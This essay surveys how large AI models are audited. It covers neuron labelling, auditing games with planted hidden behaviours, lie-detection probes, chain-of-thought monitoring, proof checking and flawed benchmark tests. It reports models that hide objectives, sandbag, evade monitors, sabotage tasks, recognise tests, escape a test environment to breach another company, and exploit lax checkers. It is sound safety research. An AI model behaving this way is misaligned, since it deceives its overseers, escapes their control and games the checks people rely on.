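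Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he still sees several of Cammarata's examples as mixtures and does not think the work significantly changes the overall picture. One neuron in the essay supposedly tracks a feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out better than an expensive one. That description may be right, but someone free to write descriptions this specific, or to look for a shape shared by cats and cars, can probably find a common thread in some arbitrary mixtures too. A fair test would check whether the description predicts the neuron's response to new examples, as the test of sparse activations did. Goodfire's researchers report in a companion paper that automated descriptions of neurons have some predictive power.

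The results from sparse models don't refute Cammarata. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found very few readable weights in dense models, but a neuron has many incoming and outgoing weights, and it could have a clear function even if no single weight does. Their dense models were also tiny, while Cammarata says that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. If he is right, developers might not need sparse training to get readable neurons, though they would still have many neurons to inspect.

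### How many neurons work together?

Goodfire's companion paper measured how many neurons a model needs at once. It used a mixture-of-experts model, which divides neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 8%. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

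inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models of different sizes. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It rose in the other three dense families too, though in one of them by a factor of only 1.4.

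The companion paper's 8% figure also left out a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranks all these neurons together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

In Lipton's terms, a large network could be decomposable, because each neuron has a meaning, but not simulatable. At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than two years of full-time work to go through the 286,000 neurons behind one token. Language models can do much of this work. Cammarata expects it to get easier as researchers label more neurons, because each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could be doing.

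But a list of labels does not show what the neurons do together, just as reading each tree in an ensemble does not show what the ensemble will predict. In Nanda's deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks form part of a plan to take over the world when both are active. Both labels would be correct, and an auditor who read them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

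The labels also depend on the text that researchers used to produce them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one aim of this research was to explain, and perhaps predict, harmful behaviour in situations nobody had anticipated. A neuron that behaves as its label predicts on ordinary text could still respond to a trigger phrase absent from that text. testingthewaters also notes that outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire's methods work on the leading companies' models, whose architectures are secret.

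## How well can a large opaque model be audited?

Labelling every neuron in a large language model would take a long time and might still miss what the neurons do together. Most auditors therefore look for unwanted behaviour by questioning the model, giving it unusual inputs, searching its activations for patterns, or reading the reasoning it writes before answering. To find out how well these methods work, researchers need models whose faults they already know.

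### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and other people try to find out what it is. The first team can then tell them whether they are right. An ordinary audit has no known answer to check against, so if the auditors find nothing, the model may be sound or the audit may have been poor.

For a game of this kind, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden reward-hacking objective, then trained it further to conceal that objective (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to black-box API access did not (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

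This is some evidence that deeper access helps, but only one team lacked it. The game also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, since someone who can search the training data may find the cause of a behaviour without looking at any activations.

Games with human auditors are hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't play again. A language model can audit the same target many times without remembering earlier attempts, so later researchers have used language models as auditors.

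### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench consists of 56 target models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model with 70 billion weights. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and another makes up citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety. A third subtly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

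Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents reporting that testers had observed the behaviour in a fictitious model called PRISM-4. They then told the model that it was PRISM-4. This second method used only descriptions of the behaviour, with no demonstrations.

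Many of the models described their planted behaviour as soon as someone asked, which would have made them too easy to audit. The researchers therefore used an automated attacker to draw out such admissions, and had a language model rewrite the replies without them. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten replies, and the other half with a stricter procedure that also penalised the original admissions. Each behaviour was planted in two ways and concealed at two levels, which gives four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in total.

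The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target and set the target's standing instructions, and it usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The auditor examined each target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs.

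This scoring is generous because an auditor gets full credit for one right guess in ten, with no penalty for the nine wrong ones. In a real audit, someone would have to investigate all ten. The auditor also knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and the success rates do not measure how often it would have reported one in a model that had none. Liu and Yang's automated auditor found nearly all the flaws planted in clinical models, but it also raised hundreds of false alarms.

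### What did the tools add?

Three of the black-box tools rely on the fact that a chatbot is a text predictor trained to use a chat format:

- With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's reply and the target has to continue from there.
- With user persona sampling, the target writes the next message from the user instead of its own reply.
- With text completion, the auditor drops the chat format and has the target continue a piece of plain text.

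These formats can reveal things the model has learned to omit from its normal replies. Each tool also had a "scaffolded" version, in which another language model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them on the target, and gave the auditor the results. A fourth black-box tool, Petri, supplied transcripts of automated conversations with the target, based on 106 preset scenarios.

The white-box tools worked on the target's activations. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network that breaks activations into features that people can label. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push the target towards a behaviour such as honesty.

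| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None, ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scaffolded tools gave the auditor no deeper access to the target than the plain versions did, but they helped the auditor use that access better. In two thirds of the runs with the plain text-completion tool, the auditor never tried it. With prefilling, it often started the target's response with words the target would probably have written anyway.

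White-box tools did help with some targets. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In the easiest version of this target, the auditor found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion. The sparse autoencoder picked up features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the auditor to ask about AI policy. The researchers had used this target while developing their tools, so the four results with tools may slightly overstate how well the tools work.

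None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. User persona sampling worked very well, because the users the target invented repeatedly claimed to work at Anthropic. With the scaffolded form of this tool, the auditor found the answer in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two versions of the model with milder concealment, and in 14 of 16 on the other.

Other tools misled the auditor. Under honesty steering, targets often admitted to misconduct they did not engage in, and the auditor followed these false leads. With the Petri transcripts, it found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But an auditor that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often, and it found the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 runs instead of 60.

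The auditor could also fail to interpret good evidence. One target, when given an impossible programming problem, wrote code that just returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable auditors may have less trouble with this.

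### Why some models were harder to audit

The way a behaviour was planted mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder concealment training, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned it from demonstrations and had the stricter training. On this second group, the hardest, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

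Scaffolded text completion led because of its results on the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the milder concealment and 82.6% with the stricter kind. Those models had just learned to predict thousands of documents about their own behaviour, so they may produce something similar when they continue plain text. The white-box tools also did best on document-trained models with milder concealment, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter concealment, they did slightly worse than ordinary chat, regardless of how the behaviour had been planted.

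Nobody knows which of these groups is most like a leading company's model that has picked up a bad habit during ordinary training. The planted behaviours may all be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a finding by Minder and colleagues that training a model further on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of its internal representations. A habit that developed gradually over the whole of training might be spread more thinly. But a natural habit could also be easier to find, because the model may never have been trained to conceal it.

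### Does black-box access suffice after all?

AuditBench uses "black-box" broadly, so its results may not conflict with the 2025 game, in which the team with only API access failed. The three best tools require the auditor to write part of the target's reply or bypass the chat format, which companies often don't let outside users do. An auditor with an ordinary chat window would be in the situation shown in the first row of the table.

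AuditBench also did not test access to training data, which the successful teams in 2025 had. Its best tools may have worked partly by recovering some of the target's training data, as when the target invented users from Anthropic. If so, the two studies agree more than they seem to, and auditors should ask for the training data at least as urgently as for the weights.

Some faults leave little trace in a model's outputs. One is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A sandbagging model's wrong answers can look just like those of a weaker model. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 auditing game, run by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

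### Trading access for data and computing power

Companies resist giving auditors deep access because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. In their experiments, a small neural network called a probe stood in for the auditor. It received whatever the auditor would be able to see and estimated something such as the probability that a reply is a lie. They compared probes of different sizes, trained with different numbers of queries and levels of access. A better method might get more out of the same resources, so the results are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

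Two of the three kinds of audit in the experiments used only tiny classifiers, each with five inputs and fewer than 900 weights, so their results may not carry over to large models.

In one of the two, which concerned fairness, the probe had to estimate the difference between a classifier's average output for two groups of people. The largest possible difference is 1. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes. Using a larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

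Access to the internals helps so little because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, and the auditor can already see the outputs. Looking at the hidden layers does not make up for having too few queries. If the outputs within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3, two queries per group give the estimated gap a standard error of 0.3, which makes it useless. With 50 queries per group, the standard error falls to 0.06.

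In the second audit, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the classifier's response to a similar input that had the opposite result. A lender could do this to make its approvals look fairer. A probe given only the yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.50), regardless of its size or the number of queries, because either answer is plausible for an unfamiliar classifier. Access to the classifier's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer added another 0.05.

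These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so the probes were still often wrong. They also depend on the developer providing the real activations for the substituted input. An auditor with the weights could more simply run the classifier on the query and compare the answers, which would expose the substitution unless the developer had supplied a different model's weights.

### Detecting lies

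For the third audit, Goyal and colleagues used four large language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models had to label statements as true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

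Giving the probes access to one hidden layer helped slightly more than giving them 30 times as many transcripts. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, they reached an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they reached 0.98. The most useful layer was the one closest to the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

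Results varied between models, which the averages don't show. A probe given only the text of the reply could detect lies with an AUROC of 0.91 for Google's Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral's model. Mistral's model was also the only one for which more data could make up for the lack of access to hidden layers. A rule about access that works well for one model might therefore require too much or too little access for another.

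Goyal and colleagues found a bigger problem when they tested the same probes on other kinds of lie. In one, a model denied knowing something because the user had said they meant harm. In another, it chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. In a third, it contradicted an established description of itself. With full access and all the data, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. When the lie was a change from the neutral answer, the probes for two of the models were close to chance.

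Training the probes on more transcripts often made them worse at detecting new kinds of lie. Performance on new kinds held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined, even as performance on the familiar kind kept improving. The probes may have learned to recognise a model that is following an instruction to deceive. A model that deceives people for some other reason might not have the same pattern in its activations.

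The lower figure is more relevant for most audits. An auditor can easily collect lies that a model told on request, but audits are meant to catch lies that nobody requested. A probe with a near-perfect score on its own test set could give false confidence.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor can read this text without special tools, and a second language model can monitor far more of it than a person could, looking for warning signs such as a plan to falsify a result. The chain of thought makes a large model partly readable even though its weights remain opaque.

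A model's written reasoning may leave out what matters. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose two measures in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. If a model works out 17 × 24 by writing "340 + 68", the text has good coverage. If it writes only that it has considered the problem carefully, the text is just as legible but has almost no coverage.

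Emmons and colleagues had a language model score both qualities, and several leading models scored well on difficult problems. These results reflect how models reason by default, and the researchers warn that the scores can't replace tests on a model that is trying to evade detection. High coverage also doesn't prove that the written steps produced the answer. A model could reach a conclusion another way and then write a complete and convincing argument for it.

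OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. It compared a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller model that reasons for longer and performs equally well. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation overall. Both models' weights are opaque, so the smaller model's advantage comes from doing more of its work in words.

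Newer models may be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

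These results call for caution because OpenAI obtained most of them by telling the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It found no sign that Astra can hide its reasoning inside text about something else, so evasion may be possible only on tasks that need little written reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. When a model writes no reasoning, a monitor can only examine its actions. This is often enough to catch a plainly destructive act, but the monitor can't easily tell deliberate underperformance from an honest failure. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

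Changes in architecture could further reduce what auditors can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that some experimental models reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which makes their reasoning harder to read even if nobody has trained them to hide it. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which runs text through some of the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before writing each word. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it is still investigating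 what did.

### Models that recognise a test

Auditors who test behaviour also have to consider whether the model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Astra before its release. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. At the highest reasoning setting, however, Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in about half of all samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

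Even a bad result can be hard to interpret. The British government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. Astra often noted in its reasoning that the environment might be a simulation, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 60 runs are much less worrying.

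A lender's scorecard doesn't have this problem. Its five inputs look the same in an audit as in ordinary use, so an auditor can assume that it will behave the same way in both.

### The access auditors actually get

Apollo worked on Astra for three days and could see the model's chain of thought on two of them. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to use an older model, GPT-5.5, to compare how often Astra recognised that it was being tested.

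The investigation of a serious incident had tighter limits. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a testing environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The only outside investigation was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Three investigators, one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

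According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigation was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and the investigators could not query the main model involved. They therefore had less than black-box access to that model. They could study what the agents had done, but they couldn't change the situation and see whether the model would do it again.

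METR said its report did not cover earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a repetition. It took no payment, and it said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. The limits therefore mattered less for the questions METR answered than for those it couldn't ask, such as whether a particular training run had encouraged the behaviour.

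According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require outside researchers to run all the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. This could take weeks or months.

The law did not require much more. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but the term mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would add audit requirements for the leading AI companies.

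Existing audit requirements mostly cover narrower systems. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion. These audits compare outcomes between groups, so they resemble the fairness experiment, in which data mattered more than access. The law does not require similar audits for the claims that seem to depend most on access, such as whether a developer has substituted its answers or a model is lying.

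Some companies have begun to voluntarily give access to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company and can see much more than outsiders. Goyal and colleagues contrast them with a larger group of outside auditors who would have more independence but less access. An embedded evaluator might be able to run the model that METR could not query, but would depend on the company for permission.

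## What changes when success can be checked?

An audit of a large model depends on the access a company grants, the questions the auditor thinks of, and whether the model detects that it is being tested. For some tasks, an auditor can avoid all three dependencies by checking each output instead. The audit then covers only the output and the checker, so it doesn't matter that the model is opaque.

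### Answers that come with certificates

Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order has to rule out 22 of them before reaching 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer, but checking them by multiplication is still almost instant.

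McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011), in *Certifying Algorithms*, argue that programmers should design software to have this property wherever they can. A certifying algorithm returns an answer together with a certificate, which is extra information that a small separate program can use to confirm that the answer is right for this particular input. The greatest common divisor is a simple example. For 8,051 and 8,633, the answer is 97, and the certificate is the pair of numbers 14 and −15, because

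14 × 8,633 − 15 × 8,051 = 97

Two divisions confirm that 97 divides both numbers. Any common divisor must also divide the left side of the equation, which equals 97, so none is larger than 97. The user needs to trust only a few lines of arithmetic and can ignore how the program found the answer.

Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher's software library, LEDA, included a test for whether a network of points and lines can be drawn flat without any lines crossing. The test once returned "no" for a network when a user already had such a drawing, which gave them a practical reason to make its answers checkable. The later version returns a drawing with every "yes" and, with every "no", identifies one of two patterns that make such a drawing impossible.

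Showing that a problem has no solution can need a much longer certificate than showing that it has one. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether variables can be set to true or false so that a list of logical clauses is satisfied, as in the puzzles that make neural networks hard to verify. If they can, the certificate is the assignment itself. Otherwise, the solver can write a proof log, a list of new clauses that each follow from earlier ones by a simple rule and end in a contradiction. For example, "a or b" and "a or not b" together imply a, while "not a or b" and "not a or not b" together imply not a. These results contradict each other, so no assignment satisfies all four clauses, and a checker can confirm this in three steps.

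In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a SAT solver to show that if you split the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups, at least one group must contain three numbers with a² + b² = c². The proof log took up about 200 terabytes, which is too much for a person to read, but a fairly short program can check it. The neural network verifiers in VNN-COMP do not yet have to supply such a log.

A proof assistant such as Lean extends this approach to mathematics in general. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Large automated tools or language models may help write the proof, but their mistakes do no harm because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. The auditor still has to trust the axioms and the kernel, but can reduce the risk of a kernel error by checking the proof with other, independently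 written kernels. The auditor must also make sure that the proof uses no extra axioms and has no gaps, which Lean lets an author leave with the keyword "sorry".

The auditor also has to read the theorem. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. An author who forgets this may prove something different from what they meant. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checks, describes a system that translates answers into Lean before trying to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. If the kernel works, the other 15.5% must have had formal statements that didn't match the original questions or answers.

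### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written mostly by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure in late November.

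For the results with a Lean proof, nobody has to trust the model or read its argument to know that the formal theorem is true. Human readers have to check the other results, and the first serious errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A proof kernel would reject a step that depended on such an error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

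Three withdrawals do not give an error rate, because nobody has checked all the other manuscripts as closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Checking is slow because there are many manuscripts and some are badly written. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

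OpenAI knew about this difficulty. In *Our First Proof submissions*, published in February 2026, it had written of another set of research problems that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks the company should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

### What a Lean proof leaves to people

A month before the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It published a Lean proof and a paper in ordinary mathematical language, which claims that a solution to the equations can break down in finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they differ.

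They first show how this can happen with a much easier theorem, which states that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, but Astra instead found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. The kernel's approval therefore shows that the theorem is true, but not that the written argument is correct.

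In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest results in the Lean code need m + 5, so they are weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean proof is no evidence that each of the paper's steps is right, not that the paper is wrong.

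They also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate all mathematical prose into a formal language. That result concerns arbitrary text with arbitrary ambiguities, so an expert can still compare one paper with its Lean version, as they did.

The mismatch probably does not affect the main result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A reader who has checked the formal statement and its definitions can rely on the Lean proof to know whether the theorem is true, but still has to check any lemma they want to use from the paper.

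Checking a proof with a kernel also doesn't establish whether the result is new or who deserves credit for it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results that the company published in August, each with a Lean proof. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The Navier–Stokes solution led to a more serious dispute. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. The proof would be equally valid either way, so an investigator would need records of what data the model had access to.

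Outsiders also can't check an output that a company keeps secret. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well founded. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. These failures matter for judging claims about how capable the model is, but not for auditing a single theorem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many other attempts failed.

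### Readable programs from an opaque model

A model can also produce a program, which an auditor can run and read. In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts AlphaEvolve among the AI research systems that are easiest to audit, because an automatic test decides what to keep rather than the model's own opinion.

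The strength of the evidence depends on the test. Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, needed 49. This claim can be checked exactly. Each matrix has 16 entries, so the method is correct if 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations between its coefficients all hold.

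AlphaEvolve also wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google says the rule recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. It chose the rule over a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug the rule and predict its behaviour. So an opaque model did the search, but the component in daily use is inspectable. However, the rule was selected for its score in a simulator, which does not guarantee that it will work as well on future jobs.

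A search this powerful also finds mistakes in the evaluator. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve, described a problem about placing points so that certain distances between them are equal. The first checker accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny rounding error. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the distances passed as equal. The researchers had to work hard to write evaluators that the system could not exploit.

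### Auditing the checker

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model changes the code, and tests check whether the change solves the problem. Developers used it for years to compare coding models.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the problem never mentions. Those 82 make up 16% of the full set of 500. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the problems that models usually solved. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

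The same tests also accept wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which an automated attacker searched for wrong changes that would pass. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled problems with a single attempt and on 28.5% after repeated attempts. Models trying to solve a problem correctly will pass with wrong code less often, but training can make a model behave somewhat like the attacker.

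Adding tests helps but can introduce new errors. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, 80 times as many tests, some models' success rates fell by more than a fifth. When other researchers asked a language model to write tests to close loopholes in coding tasks, 61.9% of its tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. For MBPP, another set of exercises, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but only about half of those accepted programs were wrong on inspection.

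Even checkers for numerical answers vary widely. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in different ways. One accepted any answer that was off by one if the right answer was at least 10,000, which is consistent with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand. An auditor can find this kind of error by reading the code or testing a few large numbers, and a developer can then correct it.

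### When passing is not proof

Multiplying the proposed factors proves a factorisation right if the product matches the original number and wrong if it doesn't. Most software tests are one-sided. A program that gives the wrong output on a valid test has a bug, but one that passes may still fail on an input nobody tried.

The chance that a passing solution is right depends on how many solutions were right to begin with and how many wrong ones the test passes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, of which 200 are right, and a test passes all the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 200 right solutions and 80 wrong ones pass, so 71% of those that pass are right. If the test passes only 1% of the wrong ones, 8 wrong solutions pass, and 96% of those that pass are right.

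Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this for several kinds of check in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. For the three programming benchmarks, the check was the set of public tests that come with each problem. For the logic puzzles, it covered only some of the conditions a solution must meet. For the mathematics problems, the model searched its own solutions for errors.

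| Problems | Wrong solutions that the check catches | Accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TACO (programming) | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 89.2% | 24.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 12.5% | 46.3% |

The public tests for TACO and CodeContests are almost equally strict, but a pass on TACO is much weaker evidence that a solution is correct. This is because fewer of the model's solutions to TACO were right, about 6% compared with 25% for CodeContests, as the figures imply. A check that works well on easy problems can therefore be unreliable on hard ones, even if it is just as strict. This is a concern for research problems, where most of a model's attempts may fail.

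Xu and colleagues assume that a failed public test always means the program is wrong. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows that this isn't always true for real software, so developers need to check the tests before trusting even a failed result.

### Does noise in the check matter?

When developers train a model with a checker, the checker's mistakes become part of what the model learns. Some studies find that even frequent mistakes do little harm, while others find that a single loophole ruins the model. Gupta and Joshi explain most of this disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of error.

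A random error has nothing to do with what the response says. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, both at random. A right answer then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. Right answers still earn more, but the difference is 0.7 instead of 1. In general, the difference is

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

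In theory, the model learns more slowly as J falls, learns nothing when J is zero, and learns to give wrong answers when J is negative. Cai and colleagues use the same relationship to correct the reward, subtracting the first error rate and dividing by J. In this example, an accepted answer earns (1 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one earns −0.14. Right answers then earn 1 on average, and wrong ones 0. The correction requires the developer to know both error rates, and it amplifies chance variation when J is small.

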